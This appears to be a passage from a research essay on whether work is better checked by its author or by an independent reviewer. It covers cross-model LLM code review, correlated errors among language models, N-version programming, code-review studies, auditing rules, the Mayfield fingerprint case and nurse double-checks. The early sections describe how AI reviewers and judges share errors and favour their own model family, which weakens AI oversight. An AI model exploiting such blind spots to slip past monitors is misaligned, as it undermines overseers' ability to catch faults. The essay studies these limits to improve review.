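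An author sometimes has useful knowledge in its weights that another company's model lacks. When Song had GPT and Gemini models review Claude's work, the reviewers raised 1,995 false alarms. An automatic keyword search attributed 187 of these to gaps in the reviewers' own knowledge. In 136 cases, the reviewer had objected that a feature or tool didn't exist when it did. A developer who uses a different model as the reviewer, instead of the author, may catch more of the author's false beliefs but also introduce some new ones.

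### How overlap weakens a second check

Shared errors limit even an unbiased, well-informed fresh reviewer. Suppose a piece of work contains 100 faults and two reviewers would each find 60% of them. The first leaves 40. If the second reviewer's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether the first one found it, it will catch 24 of those 40 and miss 16.

Now suppose the second reviewer catches only 30% of what the first one missed. That is 12 faults, so 28 get through instead of 16. The second reviewer can still have an overall recall of 60%, as long as it also finds 48 of the 60 faults that the first had already found. Testing each reviewer separately would therefore show no difference between the two situations. In general,

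faults remaining = total faults × (1 − first reviewer's recall) × (1 − second reviewer's recall on what the first missed)

The pair with overlapping errors does no better than one reviewer with a recall of 72%.

The 30% figure is realistic. In one of Song's comparisons, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and missed 94. GPT-5.4 found 64 of the 150, or 43%. If its misses had been unrelated to Claude's, it should also have found about 43% of the 94 errors Claude missed, or about 40. It found 29, or 31%. Another fresh Claude session found only 8 of the 94, partly because it found fewer errors overall.

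The last term in the formula matters most when an author has already checked its work. Cuadron and Gupta found that a fresh copy of Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 9% of the faulty code that its original session had submitted. If an author finds 60 of 100 faults and a fresh copy finds 9% of the other 40, about 36 faults remain.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they proposed *N-version programming*. Separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are unrelated, any two versions will fail together once in a million cases. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the flaps on its A310.

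In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether the failures of separately written programs are unrelated. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately but from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

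The programs were very good. Six of them never failed, and the worst got more than 99% of cases right. If program *i* fails with probability p_i and failures are independent, the chance that at least two programs fail on the same case is

P = 1 − P(none fail) − P(exactly one fails)

where P(none fail) is the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). With the failure rates in the experiment, this predicts about 127 joint failures in a million cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). There were 1,255. In two cases, eight of the programs failed together.

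About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. The shared faults the researchers examined all involved students from both universities, so local teaching doesn't explain them. The student with the most experience of such systems, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

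Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others. That alone would make reviewers' errors overlap too. Suppose that 50 of the 100 faults are obvious, so that any reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each one, and 50 are subtle, with a chance of 30%. Each reviewer still finds 60% of the faults on average. But the first reviewer misses 5 obvious faults and 35 subtle ones, and the second finds about 15 of those 40. That leaves about 25 faults, compared with 16 if all the faults were equally hard to find.

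Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse these critics of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that extra versions may still help, but by less than the theory predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students, using the original specification, 23 models from several companies, and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many of them contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle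 is sometimes enough. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

Taking a majority vote among three programs still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of this drop came from outvoting one very bad program that caused more than half of all the failures. Voting among different programs protected well against unusual mistakes but poorly against common ones, because two programs with the same fault can outvote a correct one. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

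These experiments are about writing programs, which is a different task from reviewing them. A student who would never have thought of the 180-degree case might still understand it on seeing it in someone else's code. But if that code also omits the case, nothing in it prompts the reviewer to think of it.

### Language models with the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. On one public leaderboard, which compared 71 models on 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random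 picks.

Using another company's model made little difference. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the second. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when different companies had built the models. This may be partly because strong models get the easy questions right and fail mainly on those with a very tempting wrong option or an incorrect official answer.

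Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. Suppose that out of 100 questions with four options, the judge gets 80 right, the other model gets 60 right, and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on nine of those 15, the judge marks those nine as right. It also marks five right answers as wrong, because it got those questions wrong itself. The other model therefore scores 64% instead of 60%. If the two models had agreed only as often as chance predicts, the two kinds of mistake would have cancelled out. In the study, judges overrated nearly all weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

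A real reviewer can read the reasoning behind an answer, so it may do better than this. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favour models whose answers resemble their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews other research showing that judges favour models from their own family even after researchers adjust for quality. So a developer who switches to another model from the same family to avoid self-preference may avoid only part of it.

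Errors in forecasts overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Averaging three equally good forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + 2r) ÷ 3, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. This reduces the variance by only 15% at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% at 0.2. Some of the overlap is unavoidable, though, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

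The same doubt applies to tests of reviewers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automatic judge, on marking work against a list of criteria. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human markers, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Both kinds may have shared a bias from training, or applied the criteria more literally than people do. But the human markers also disagreed among themselves on some items, so some of the apparent shared errors may be ordinary disagreements with whoever supplied the answer key.

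## Records from software teams: authors, testers and code reviewers

Software companies have had programmers check one another's work since at least the 1970s, and some companies counted the faults that each check found. Unlike most of the experiments, these counts concern real programs and accidental mistakes. But teams decide who reviews what for practical reasons, so any difference their records show between authors and reviewers may have little to do with authorship.

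### From inspections to reviews of each change

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes IBM's procedure, a formal meeting of about four people with assigned roles. A moderator, usually from an unrelated project, ran the meeting. The others were the designer, the coder who turned the design into a program, and the tester. If one person had done all three jobs, other programmers took over the roles of coder and tester, so the author always judged the work alongside other people.

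The participants first studied the material alone, using a checklist and a list of the errors that recent inspections had found most often. At the meeting, one of them, the reader, explained the work in their own words and covered every branch of the logic. In design inspections, the reader was usually the coder, who hadn't designed the work. This helps because designers already know what they meant. If the designer has left out a step, the coder can't fill it in from memory and may explain the design wrongly, and the designer will hear the mistake. Hewlett-Packard's later version had six roles but treated reading aloud as unnecessary, according to teaching notes from the University of St Andrews.

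The team recorded errors without discussing how to fix them. The author then fixed them and the moderator checked the fixes. If more than 5% of the material had changed, the team inspected all of it again. Fagan also insisted that managers should never use the results to appraise programmers, a practice that would give authors a reason to dispute the errors found.

IBM also used walk-throughs, less formal meetings that the author usually planned and led. In one comparison, later testing found 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in inspected code than in code reviewed by walk-through. Putting someone other than the author in charge may have helped, but inspections also had trained moderators, checklists and a check on repairs, and Fagan didn't test the effect of each separately.

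In a later experiment on a working software project, researchers randomly picked one, two or four reviewers for each inspection from a pool of 11 experienced developers, and sometimes had a second team inspect the same code. Neither the number of reviewers nor the second team significantly affected how well the inspections detected defects, though some combinations took much longer. A single reviewer may therefore provide much of the benefit of a larger team.

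Most teams now review each change before adding it to the shared code. Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016), in *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, describe how this works at Sony Mobile. A programmer uploads a change to Gerrit, a review tool, where other developers comment on it and score it. If a score is negative, the programmer revises the change and asks for another review. The change also needs a positive verification score, which means somebody has tested it.

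This kind of review requires no meeting or checklist. The reviewers, who may now include an AI model, work at different times and can see one another's comments. They may already know the code. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* found that reviewers on such projects were experts who concentrated on small changes in their own area.

### Testing one's own program

In *The Art of Software Testing* (1979), Glenford Myers advised programmers not to test their own programs. Testing means trying to make a program fail, and Myers thought programmers would find it hard to want that right after building one. A programmer who had misunderstood the specification would also carry the misunderstanding into the tests, although a second programmer might make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson later found. Myers thought programmers could test their own programs, but that other people would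 do it better.

Myers had little direct evidence for the rule. In his own experiment, *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978), 59 highly experienced professionals looked for errors in a small program using seven methods. Reading the code in a group worked about as well as the methods that used a computer. In the best methods, judged by errors found and by cost, two people tested the program independently and then pooled their findings.

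Everyone worked on the same program, so the experiment had no group of authors to compare with the others. It supports adding a second tester who works independently, which is different from replacing the author. Individuals also differed enormously, so a team that replaces a skilled author with a mediocre tester could easily lose more than it gains.

The records from Sony Mobile, which cover about 20,000 changes by about 1,000 authors, come closer to testing the rule. Shimagaki and colleagues looked for features that predicted whether a component of the phone's software would turn out to have a defect after release. Components with more changes that only the author had tested were more likely to have one (p = 0.012). In the statistical model, each such change raises the odds of a defect by about 2%, so ten raise them by about 22%.

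However, this measure is the number of self-tested changes, not their share of all changes. A component that changes often will have more of them even if its authors test no larger a share of their own changes than other authors do. The model adjusts for the amount of changed code and the number of authors, but this may not remove the problem completely.

The researchers also interviewed 15 employees. Four of five teams admitted that an author's tests reflected the author's own point of view. But one engineer, whose components ranged from the hardware up to the applications, said "I am the one who can test my commit properly" (a commit is a recorded change). Other employees said it was difficult to describe the test environment to somebody else and to find a person with the right expertise. In a later questionnaire, 20 of 23 senior developers agreed that self-testing could bias the tests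 but was a tempting shortcut under time pressure. The researchers had recruited the interviewees through a meeting where they presented the statistical results, so the interviews were not an independent check on those results.

### What authors find before anyone else looks

The best records of authors checking their own programs come from the Personal Software Process, a training method that Watts Humphrey published in 1995. Programmers write a series of small programs and log every defect, noting when they made it and when they removed it. They also learn to review their own design and code with a checklist before compiling the code into a form the computer can run.

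In 2009 Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed two sets of these records, covering 371 and 246 programs. Authors who reviewed no more than 200 lines an hour found nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. So authors can find many of their own defects if they review methodically and slowly.

Fagan's inspection figures are higher. At the insurance company Aetna, teams of three to five people inspected an eight-module program and found 38 errors per thousand statements. The programmers' later tests found another eight per thousand, so the inspections found 82% of the total. No more turned up in acceptance testing or the first six months of use. In one project at IBM, inspections found about two thirds of all errors reported during development.

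Subtracting one set of figures from the other would be a mistake, because Fagan's teams inspected code only after it had compiled, while Humphrey's programmers reviewed theirs earlier, when it still contained typing slips that the compiler would have caught anyway. The two kinds of record also cover different lengths of time in a program's life.

Suppose an author's review finds 30 faults, 20 of them slips of this kind. The compiler then finds 10 more slips, tests find 10 deeper faults, and users later find 5 more.

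| How the review is scored | Faults found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All faults known by the end of testing | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Only faults the compiler can't catch | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| The same, including faults found in use | 10 of 25 | 40% |

Another weakness of the course records is that they make self-review look better than it is, because the author usually also does the testing and keeps the log. A fault that the author can't recognise at any stage never enters the log, so it doesn't lower the review's score.

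Inspections also have the advantage of involving several people. Fagan estimated that inspecting a piece of systems software took four people a total of 90 to 100 hours, including preparation and repairs. Authors took part in Fagan's inspections and may have found some of the errors themselves while listening to the reader.

The kinds of error found at Aetna are a little more informative than the totals. About half the errors the inspections found were logic errors, and most of these were things the programmers had left out rather than got wrong. An author who remembers what the code was meant to do should be worst at noticing omissions. But nobody recorded how many of them the two programmers would have found by carefully reviewing the code themselves.

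Programmers at Sony Mobile also reviewed their own changes, often revising them several times before anyone commented. Components whose changes varied more in size between revisions had fewer defects after release, and Shimagaki and colleagues think this partly reflects self-review. Two engineers said they reread their code in the browser because it looked different there than in their editor, which helped them catch easy mistakes. The 2009 proofreading study suggested the opposite about changing the look of a text, though the engineers' account is only the impression of two people.

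### Reviewed, unreviewed and self-approved changes

Bavota and Russo (2015), in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, compared code changes that other people had reviewed with unreviewed changes in three large open-source systems. The unreviewed changes were about twice as likely to introduce a defect.

A 2014 study of the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK had more mixed results. The researchers measured what share of the changes to each component had been reviewed, then counted the defects found after release. They adjusted for other possible predictors of defects, such as the component's size and its earlier defects. In two of four releases, components with a larger share of reviewed changes had significantly fewer defects. In the other two, review coverage did not usefully improve the prediction of defects.

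The raw counts vary even more. The table leaves out VTK, which had only eight fully reviewed components.

| Release | Defective components, every change reviewed | Defective components, some changes unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

In ITK, fully reviewed components did worse than the others. Developers may have been working more on those components, which would lead to both more reviews and more new faults. Review itself is unlikely to have damaged them. By contrast, one defect-prone part of Qt had few reviewed changes because its developers had started it before the project adopted the review tool, in an area where the rules were lax. That code was probably risky for several reasons besides the missing reviews.

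The 2014 researchers then counted the changes that only the author had approved, looking only at fully reviewed components. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted five additional defects for components where authors had approved at least 84% of the changes themselves. In Qt 5.1.0 and ITK, self-approval had no significant effect. Components with more changes that nobody had commented on had more defects in all three releases, so a lack of discussion was a more consistent warning sign than self-approval.

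Self-approval didn't help predict defects at Sony Mobile either, nor did the share of changes that had been reviewed. The company required other team members to review internally written code, so self-approved changes may have been too rare to have a visible effect. The share of a component's history that came from inside the company predicted defects better. Components with more code from outside had more defects, and 23 of 25 senior developers agreed that such code took more time and effort to understand and repair.

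Even a strong link between self-approval and defects wouldn't show that authors are worse judges than other people. Authors have presumably decided that a change is good enough before they upload it for review, so the comparison is between changes checked by two people and changes checked by one.

Self-approved and reviewed changes also differ in who wrote them and in the changes themselves. Self-approval may look safe if a project allows it only for its most skilled developers, or dangerous if developers do it mostly when a deadline is close. In the 2014 study, the number of occasional contributors to a component predicted defects better than any measure of review, which suggests that who wrote the code matters a great deal.

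Reviewers also have their own work to do. A senior architect at Sony Mobile described a long queue of reviews, ordered by the team's priorities rather than by the size or complexity of each change. A change can wait for days, get a few minutes' attention, and be recorded as a long review. Authors have more time for their own change, but they also want to finish it. None of the statistical models can fully separate these differences in skill, time and motive from the effect of having written the code.

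A team could learn more by randomly choosing some of the changes that authors would normally approve alone and sending them to a second person. Apart from the extra review, the two groups would differ only by chance, so comparing them would measure the value of adding a reviewer. To compare an author with a reviewer, the team would also need to record what each found before either saw the other's comments.

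### Understanding somebody else's change

Counting defects may also miss much of what reviewers do. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. People gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but the reviews were less about defects than they had expected. Reviews also spread knowledge, kept team members aware of one another's work, and produced alternative solutions.

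Bacchelli and Bird found that the key to a review was understanding the code and the reason for the change. Developers used many methods to gain this understanding, and their review tools provided little of what they needed. A fresh reviewer has to spend time learning what the author already knows. The reviewer may still not understand the change well enough to see a deep fault, and will then comment on whatever is easier to judge.

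A fresh reviewer may lack the background to judge the work, a drawback that is easy to miss in short experiments. Finding a misprint or a wrong sum takes almost no background, but reviewing a change to a large program may take a lot. The author can help by explaining the change, but may pass on the same misunderstanding that caused the fault. Fagan's reader avoided some of that risk by explaining the work back to the author.

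### Comments and votes that other reviewers can see

An earlier reviewer can influence even someone who had no part in writing the code. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether an existing comment steers the next reviewer towards one kind of bug and away from others. They kept the results of 85 developers who took the task seriously, out of 243 people who opened the experiment. Nearly three quarters of the 85 had at least three years of professional experience.

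Each developer reviewed one of two Java programs, each with three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. Half saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. In the first program, the matching bugs were both failures to check for a missing value, which can crash the program. Reviewers rarely look for this when the value comes from another part of the code, because they assume that part has already checked it. In the second program, the matching bugs both made the program return a wrong result in unusual cases.

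| Bug the reviewer could still find | With the comment | Without the comment |
|---|---|---|
| First program: second missing-value bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First program: wrong-result bug | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second program: second wrong-result bug | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second program: missing-value bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant (p < 0.001). In that row, the comment multiplied the odds of finding the second bug by about 12, though the sample was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 68. When the comment was about a kind of bug that reviewers already look for, it made no clear difference, even though half of the developers who found the second bug said the comment had extremely influenced them.

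Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs, so teams have no reason to hide them. The evidence that comments act as reminders is good, but the evidence that they don't distract reviewers is weaker. In the first program, the share of reviewers who found the other bug was 16 percentage points lower with the comment than without it. That difference could easily be chance in a group of 38, but a real drop of that size would matter.

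The comment in this experiment was also correct and critical. "Looks good to me" is closer to the verdict of an author who has already approved the work, and it might make the next reviewer less careful, but Spadini and colleagues didn't test this. In Song's trial with Claude, a second review that could see the first did worse than a review in a new session, although Claude had also written the first review.

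Myers's most successful pairs suggest a way to keep both benefits. Reviewers could write down their own findings first, then read one another's comments and look again for the kinds of bug they had forgotten. They would find some of the same bugs, which Spadini and colleagues count as a drawback of working separately.

Most evidence about visible approval comes from records of votes. *Review Dynamics and Their Impact on Software Quality* (Thongtanunam and Hassan, 2021) examined 83,750 patches from Qt and OpenStack, a large open-source project for running data centres. Reviewers were more likely to approve a patch if a larger share of the earlier votes were positive, if earlier reviewers had commented less, or if they had often reviewed the same author's work. This visible information was more strongly linked to the vote than features of the patch were. One reviewer wrote that they would give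 a patch a +2 because a colleague had "already +1'd this patch".

That reviewer was openly following somebody else's vote, but most agreement doesn't need that explanation. Suppose 80 of 100 patches are sound, and every reviewer independently approves 90% of sound patches and 40% of faulty ones. The first reviewer will approve 80 patches, and the second will approve 68 of those, or 85%. Of the 20 that the first reviewer rejects, the second will approve 12, or 60%. The first vote predicts the second, even though neither reviewer has seen the other's vote, because both are responding to the quality of the patch.

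The share of reviewers who voted in line with earlier ones was significantly linked to defects in the patch. But this link was weaker than those for the patch's own features and the amount of reviewing activity, and Thongtanunam and Hassan don't think teams should worry much about it.

Reviewers sometimes contradict an earlier approval. Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021), in *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, studied patches in the same two communities that had both positive and negative scores. The positive scores came first in 70% of these patches. This figure doesn't rule out the influence of earlier votes, because it leaves out every patch on which a doubtful reviewer gave in and agreed. The order may also reflect the procedure. After a negative vote, the author often revises the patch before anybody else scores it, so a positive vote has fewer chances to come second.

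## Professions that require a second judge

Some professions require that someone other than the person who did the work check it. Accountants may not audit certain figures that their own firm produced, fingerprint laboratories have a second examiner confirm a match, and many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a child receives it. These rules are evidence about self-review only if somebody has compared the errors made with and without the independent check, and most of those comparisons come from hospitals.

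### Auditors and bank models

Suppose an accounting firm values a company's brand at $200 million, and the company puts that figure in its accounts. If the same firm then audits the accounts, it has to judge its own valuation. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes the profession's international ethics code, calls this a *self-review threat*. IESBA (2025) defines it as the risk that accountants won't properly evaluate earlier judgements or work that they now rely on, whether their own or those of someone else in their firm.

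By this definition, the threat remains even if a colleague who has never seen the valuation does the audit, because that colleague still has a reason not to embarrass the firm.

The rules are strictest for audit clients that are public interest entities (PIEs), such as listed companies and banks. IESBA's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021) tightened them. ICAEW's *Provision of non-assurance services* explains that a firm may not provide such a client with any non-assurance service that might create a self-review threat, which can include valuations and even advice. IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator, includes valuations and tax planning in its *Prohibition List for PIE Audit Clients*, whatever the amount involved.

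The ban covers services that *might* create the threat, so nobody has to show that an auditor judged anything badly. The code doesn't measure how much worse auditors judge their own firm's work. That would be difficult to measure because companies choose which services to buy, and those that buy a lot of advice from their auditor may differ in other ways. The ban is also meant to help investors trust the audit, since they might reasonably distrust a firm that checks its own work, even if it does so accurately. The ban could therefore be a good rule even if self-review did no harm to auditors' judgement.

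Banks use statistical models to estimate things such as how many borrowers will fail to repay. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance that people who had neither built nor used a model should generally validate it, or check that it works as intended. They replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they withdrew, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

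The Federal Reserve's new *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is less strict about separation. It still recommends criticism by experts with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", who also need to understand the model and have enough standing to get it changed. But it treats the rigour of a validation as more important than the validators' place in the organisation. The guidance isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't cover generative or agentic AI.

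The regulators say that the changes reflect supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. They don't cite a comparison of models validated by insiders and by outsiders. Some of the checks they recommend depend less on who does them. For example, if a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 5% do, its developer can see the error as easily as anyone else. The regulators also warn that one mistake could affect every model that shares the same assumptions or data. A separate validator who accepts the same mistaken assumption would miss the error too.

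### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. The FBI searched its database for one of the prints and got a list of 20 candidates. An examiner decided the print belonged to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match and a unit chief agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. Two weeks later, the Spanish police identified an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source of the print, and the FBI withdrew its identification.

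FBI rules already required a second examiner to verify every identification. But the verifier knew what the first examiner had concluded, which could influence the check.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) names the unusual similarity of Mayfield's and Daoud's prints as a major cause of the misidentification. Examiners compare the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. Ten such points in the print from the bag were arranged much like points on both men's fingers. But the FBI had counted 15 matching points, and the other five didn't exist. The examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear print to decide what they were seeing in the blurred print from the bag.

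The Inspector General's list of the 15 points shows this happening. Before searching the database, the first examiner marked six of them as endings or splits, and was right about three. After comparing the print with Mayfield's, the examiner had changed four of the six and was right about only one. Six points are very few, but this is a rare record of the same person judging the same evidence before and after seeing something that could bias the judgement.

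It is less clear whether the verifier was biased. The verifier declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, but had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, so the check probably wasn't hasty. The unit chief admitted that respect for the two examiners had biased the chief's own review, but that review wasn't a full examination, and no rule had required one. The Inspector General also gave weight to the opinion of an outside expert, whom the court had appointed after the arrest and who made the same mistake despite having no FBI colleagues to please. The investigators therefore found too little evidence to blame the verification procedure.

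The expert's mistake is weak evidence that the procedure was harmless. The expert was independent of the FBI but knew its conclusion in advance, because the court had asked for a review of the FBI's identification. The expert also did some reasoning backward. At first the expert couldn't tell whether one patch of the print came from the same finger as the rest, but when the patch didn't match Mayfield's print, the expert concluded that it might belong to another finger or another person. The case shows that an examiner can make this error without loyalty to colleagues, but we can't tell from it what somebody who hadn't heard the FBI's conclusion would have decided.

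Hiding that conclusion might not have prevented the error. A blind verifier would still have compared Mayfield's print, with the same ten similar points, and that similarity could have misled both the verifier and the first examiner.

The laboratory's record of disagreements is also suspicious. The unit chief, in the post since 2001, had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been careful because they knew that someone would check their work, but the verifiers may also have agreed too easily.

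The FBI also missed a chance to correct itself before the arrest. On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that Mayfield's prints didn't match. Two days later, without finding out why, the FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in its identification. The Inspector General thought the laboratory should have learned the reasons and then given the prints to an examiner who hadn't already committed to an answer.

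By April the examiners also knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist, which they hadn't known when they made the match. The unit chief conceded that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. These facts had no bearing on whether the fingerprints matched, but the investigators thought they had probably made the examiners less willing to reconsider.

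### Five examiners and their old matches

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron used the Mayfield case to test whether a misleading story could change an expert's judgement. They recruited five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to an unannounced test within the next 12 months.

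The researchers then found a pair of prints for each examiner that the examiner had judged a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague gave each examiner their old pair, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for a judgement based only on the prints.

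Only one of the five again called the pair a match. Three said the prints definitely didn't match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Five people is a tiny sample, and nobody rejudged their old prints without the story. Some of the changes could therefore have been ordinary inconsistency. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same prints again reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. If each of the five had a 10% chance of changing their mind, the chance that at least four would do so is

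5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. The story almost certainly had an effect, unless these prints were much harder to judge consistently than those in the other research. But the sample is too small to show how large the effect usually is, and the story was unusually strong. Few examiners ever hear that the match in front of them is a famous mistake.

Like the participants in the experiment by Trouche and colleagues, the examiners didn't know they were reviewing their own work, so they had no reason to defend it. Trouche's participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the examiners became less accurate. Thinking that the work is someone else's doesn't help a reviewer who has also heard that it is wrong.

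Context seems to matter most when the evidence is unclear. Dror and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an emotional story made students more likely to see a match between ambiguous fingerprints but had little effect when the prints clearly matched or clearly didn't. In a 2009 experiment on the verification step, context also influenced fingerprint specialists, though less strongly than novices.

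### Blind verification and sequential unmasking

After the Mayfield case, the FBI changed what a verifier knows and when an examiner sees the suspect's print. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes the new procedures.

In *blind verification*, the second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded. If blind verifiers received only matches, they could guess the conclusion just from being asked. To prevent this, the FBI first tried to prepare decoy prints, but this took too long. Instead, it sends blind verifiers every case in which the first examiner reached a conclusion about only one print, even if that conclusion was "no match" or "inconclusive". A supervisor picks a verifier from a different team and provides an unmarked photograph. Examiners told the investigators that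 they couldn't guess the earlier conclusion. For most other matches, the second examiner still knows the first one's conclusion.

In *sequential unmasking*, an examiner judges the evidence and records that judgement before learning the context. FBI examiners must now mark the features of a crime-scene print on a photograph before they look at any suspect's print. If they notice another feature during the comparison, they mark it on a second photograph and leave the first unchanged.

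An examiner can still change their mind, and sometimes should, because a clear print may reveal a real feature that was easy to overlook. But the record shows which features the examiner found without the clear print. With such a record in the Mayfield case, another examiner could have seen that four points had changed after the comparison and asked why.

It isn't clear how many errors these procedures prevent. The FBI had examiners blindly verify 174 older identifications, each based on a single print and a database search, and they confirmed all of them. If blind verifiers catch every false match, the true error rate was probably below about 1.7%, since a higher rate would usually have produced at least one error among 174. This is reassuring about the FBI's earlier work, but blind verification didn't change any of the results. The verifiers might also have been fooled by the same similar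 prints as the original examiners.

Examiners became more willing to disagree. By 2011, every examiner the investigators interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements over a verification, which had been extremely unusual before. Blinding may have helped, but the laboratory had also stopped treating disagreements as errors. The investigators relied on examiners' accounts rather than a count of disagreements.

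### Two nurses and one dose

In a hospital *double-check*, two nurses confirm details such as the patient, the drug and the dose before giving a medicine. The usual advice, according to *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, is to make the two checks independent. A nurse who holds up a syringe and says, "This is five millilitres, isn't it?" primes the other to agree.

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of them. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

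| What the nurses did when policy required a double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete double-check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses nearly always followed the double-checking policy, but they almost never checked independently of each other. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check than without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a useful benefit and a small harm are both still possible. Double-checking also had no clear effect on how serious the errors could have been.

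This is fairly good evidence that primed double-checks don't prevent most errors, but it provides almost no evidence about independent ones, because 36 doses are too few to reveal a difference.

The results were better when nurses had a choice. Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did it for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses (p = 0.02), and the potential harm was also lower. Perhaps nurses pay more attention to a check they have asked for than to a compulsory one. But the nurses who asked may also have been more careful or less busy. On the other hand, nurses presumably ask for help with difficult doses, which would make double-checking look less useful than it is.

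Other studies haven't settled the question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no link between double-checking and errors, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

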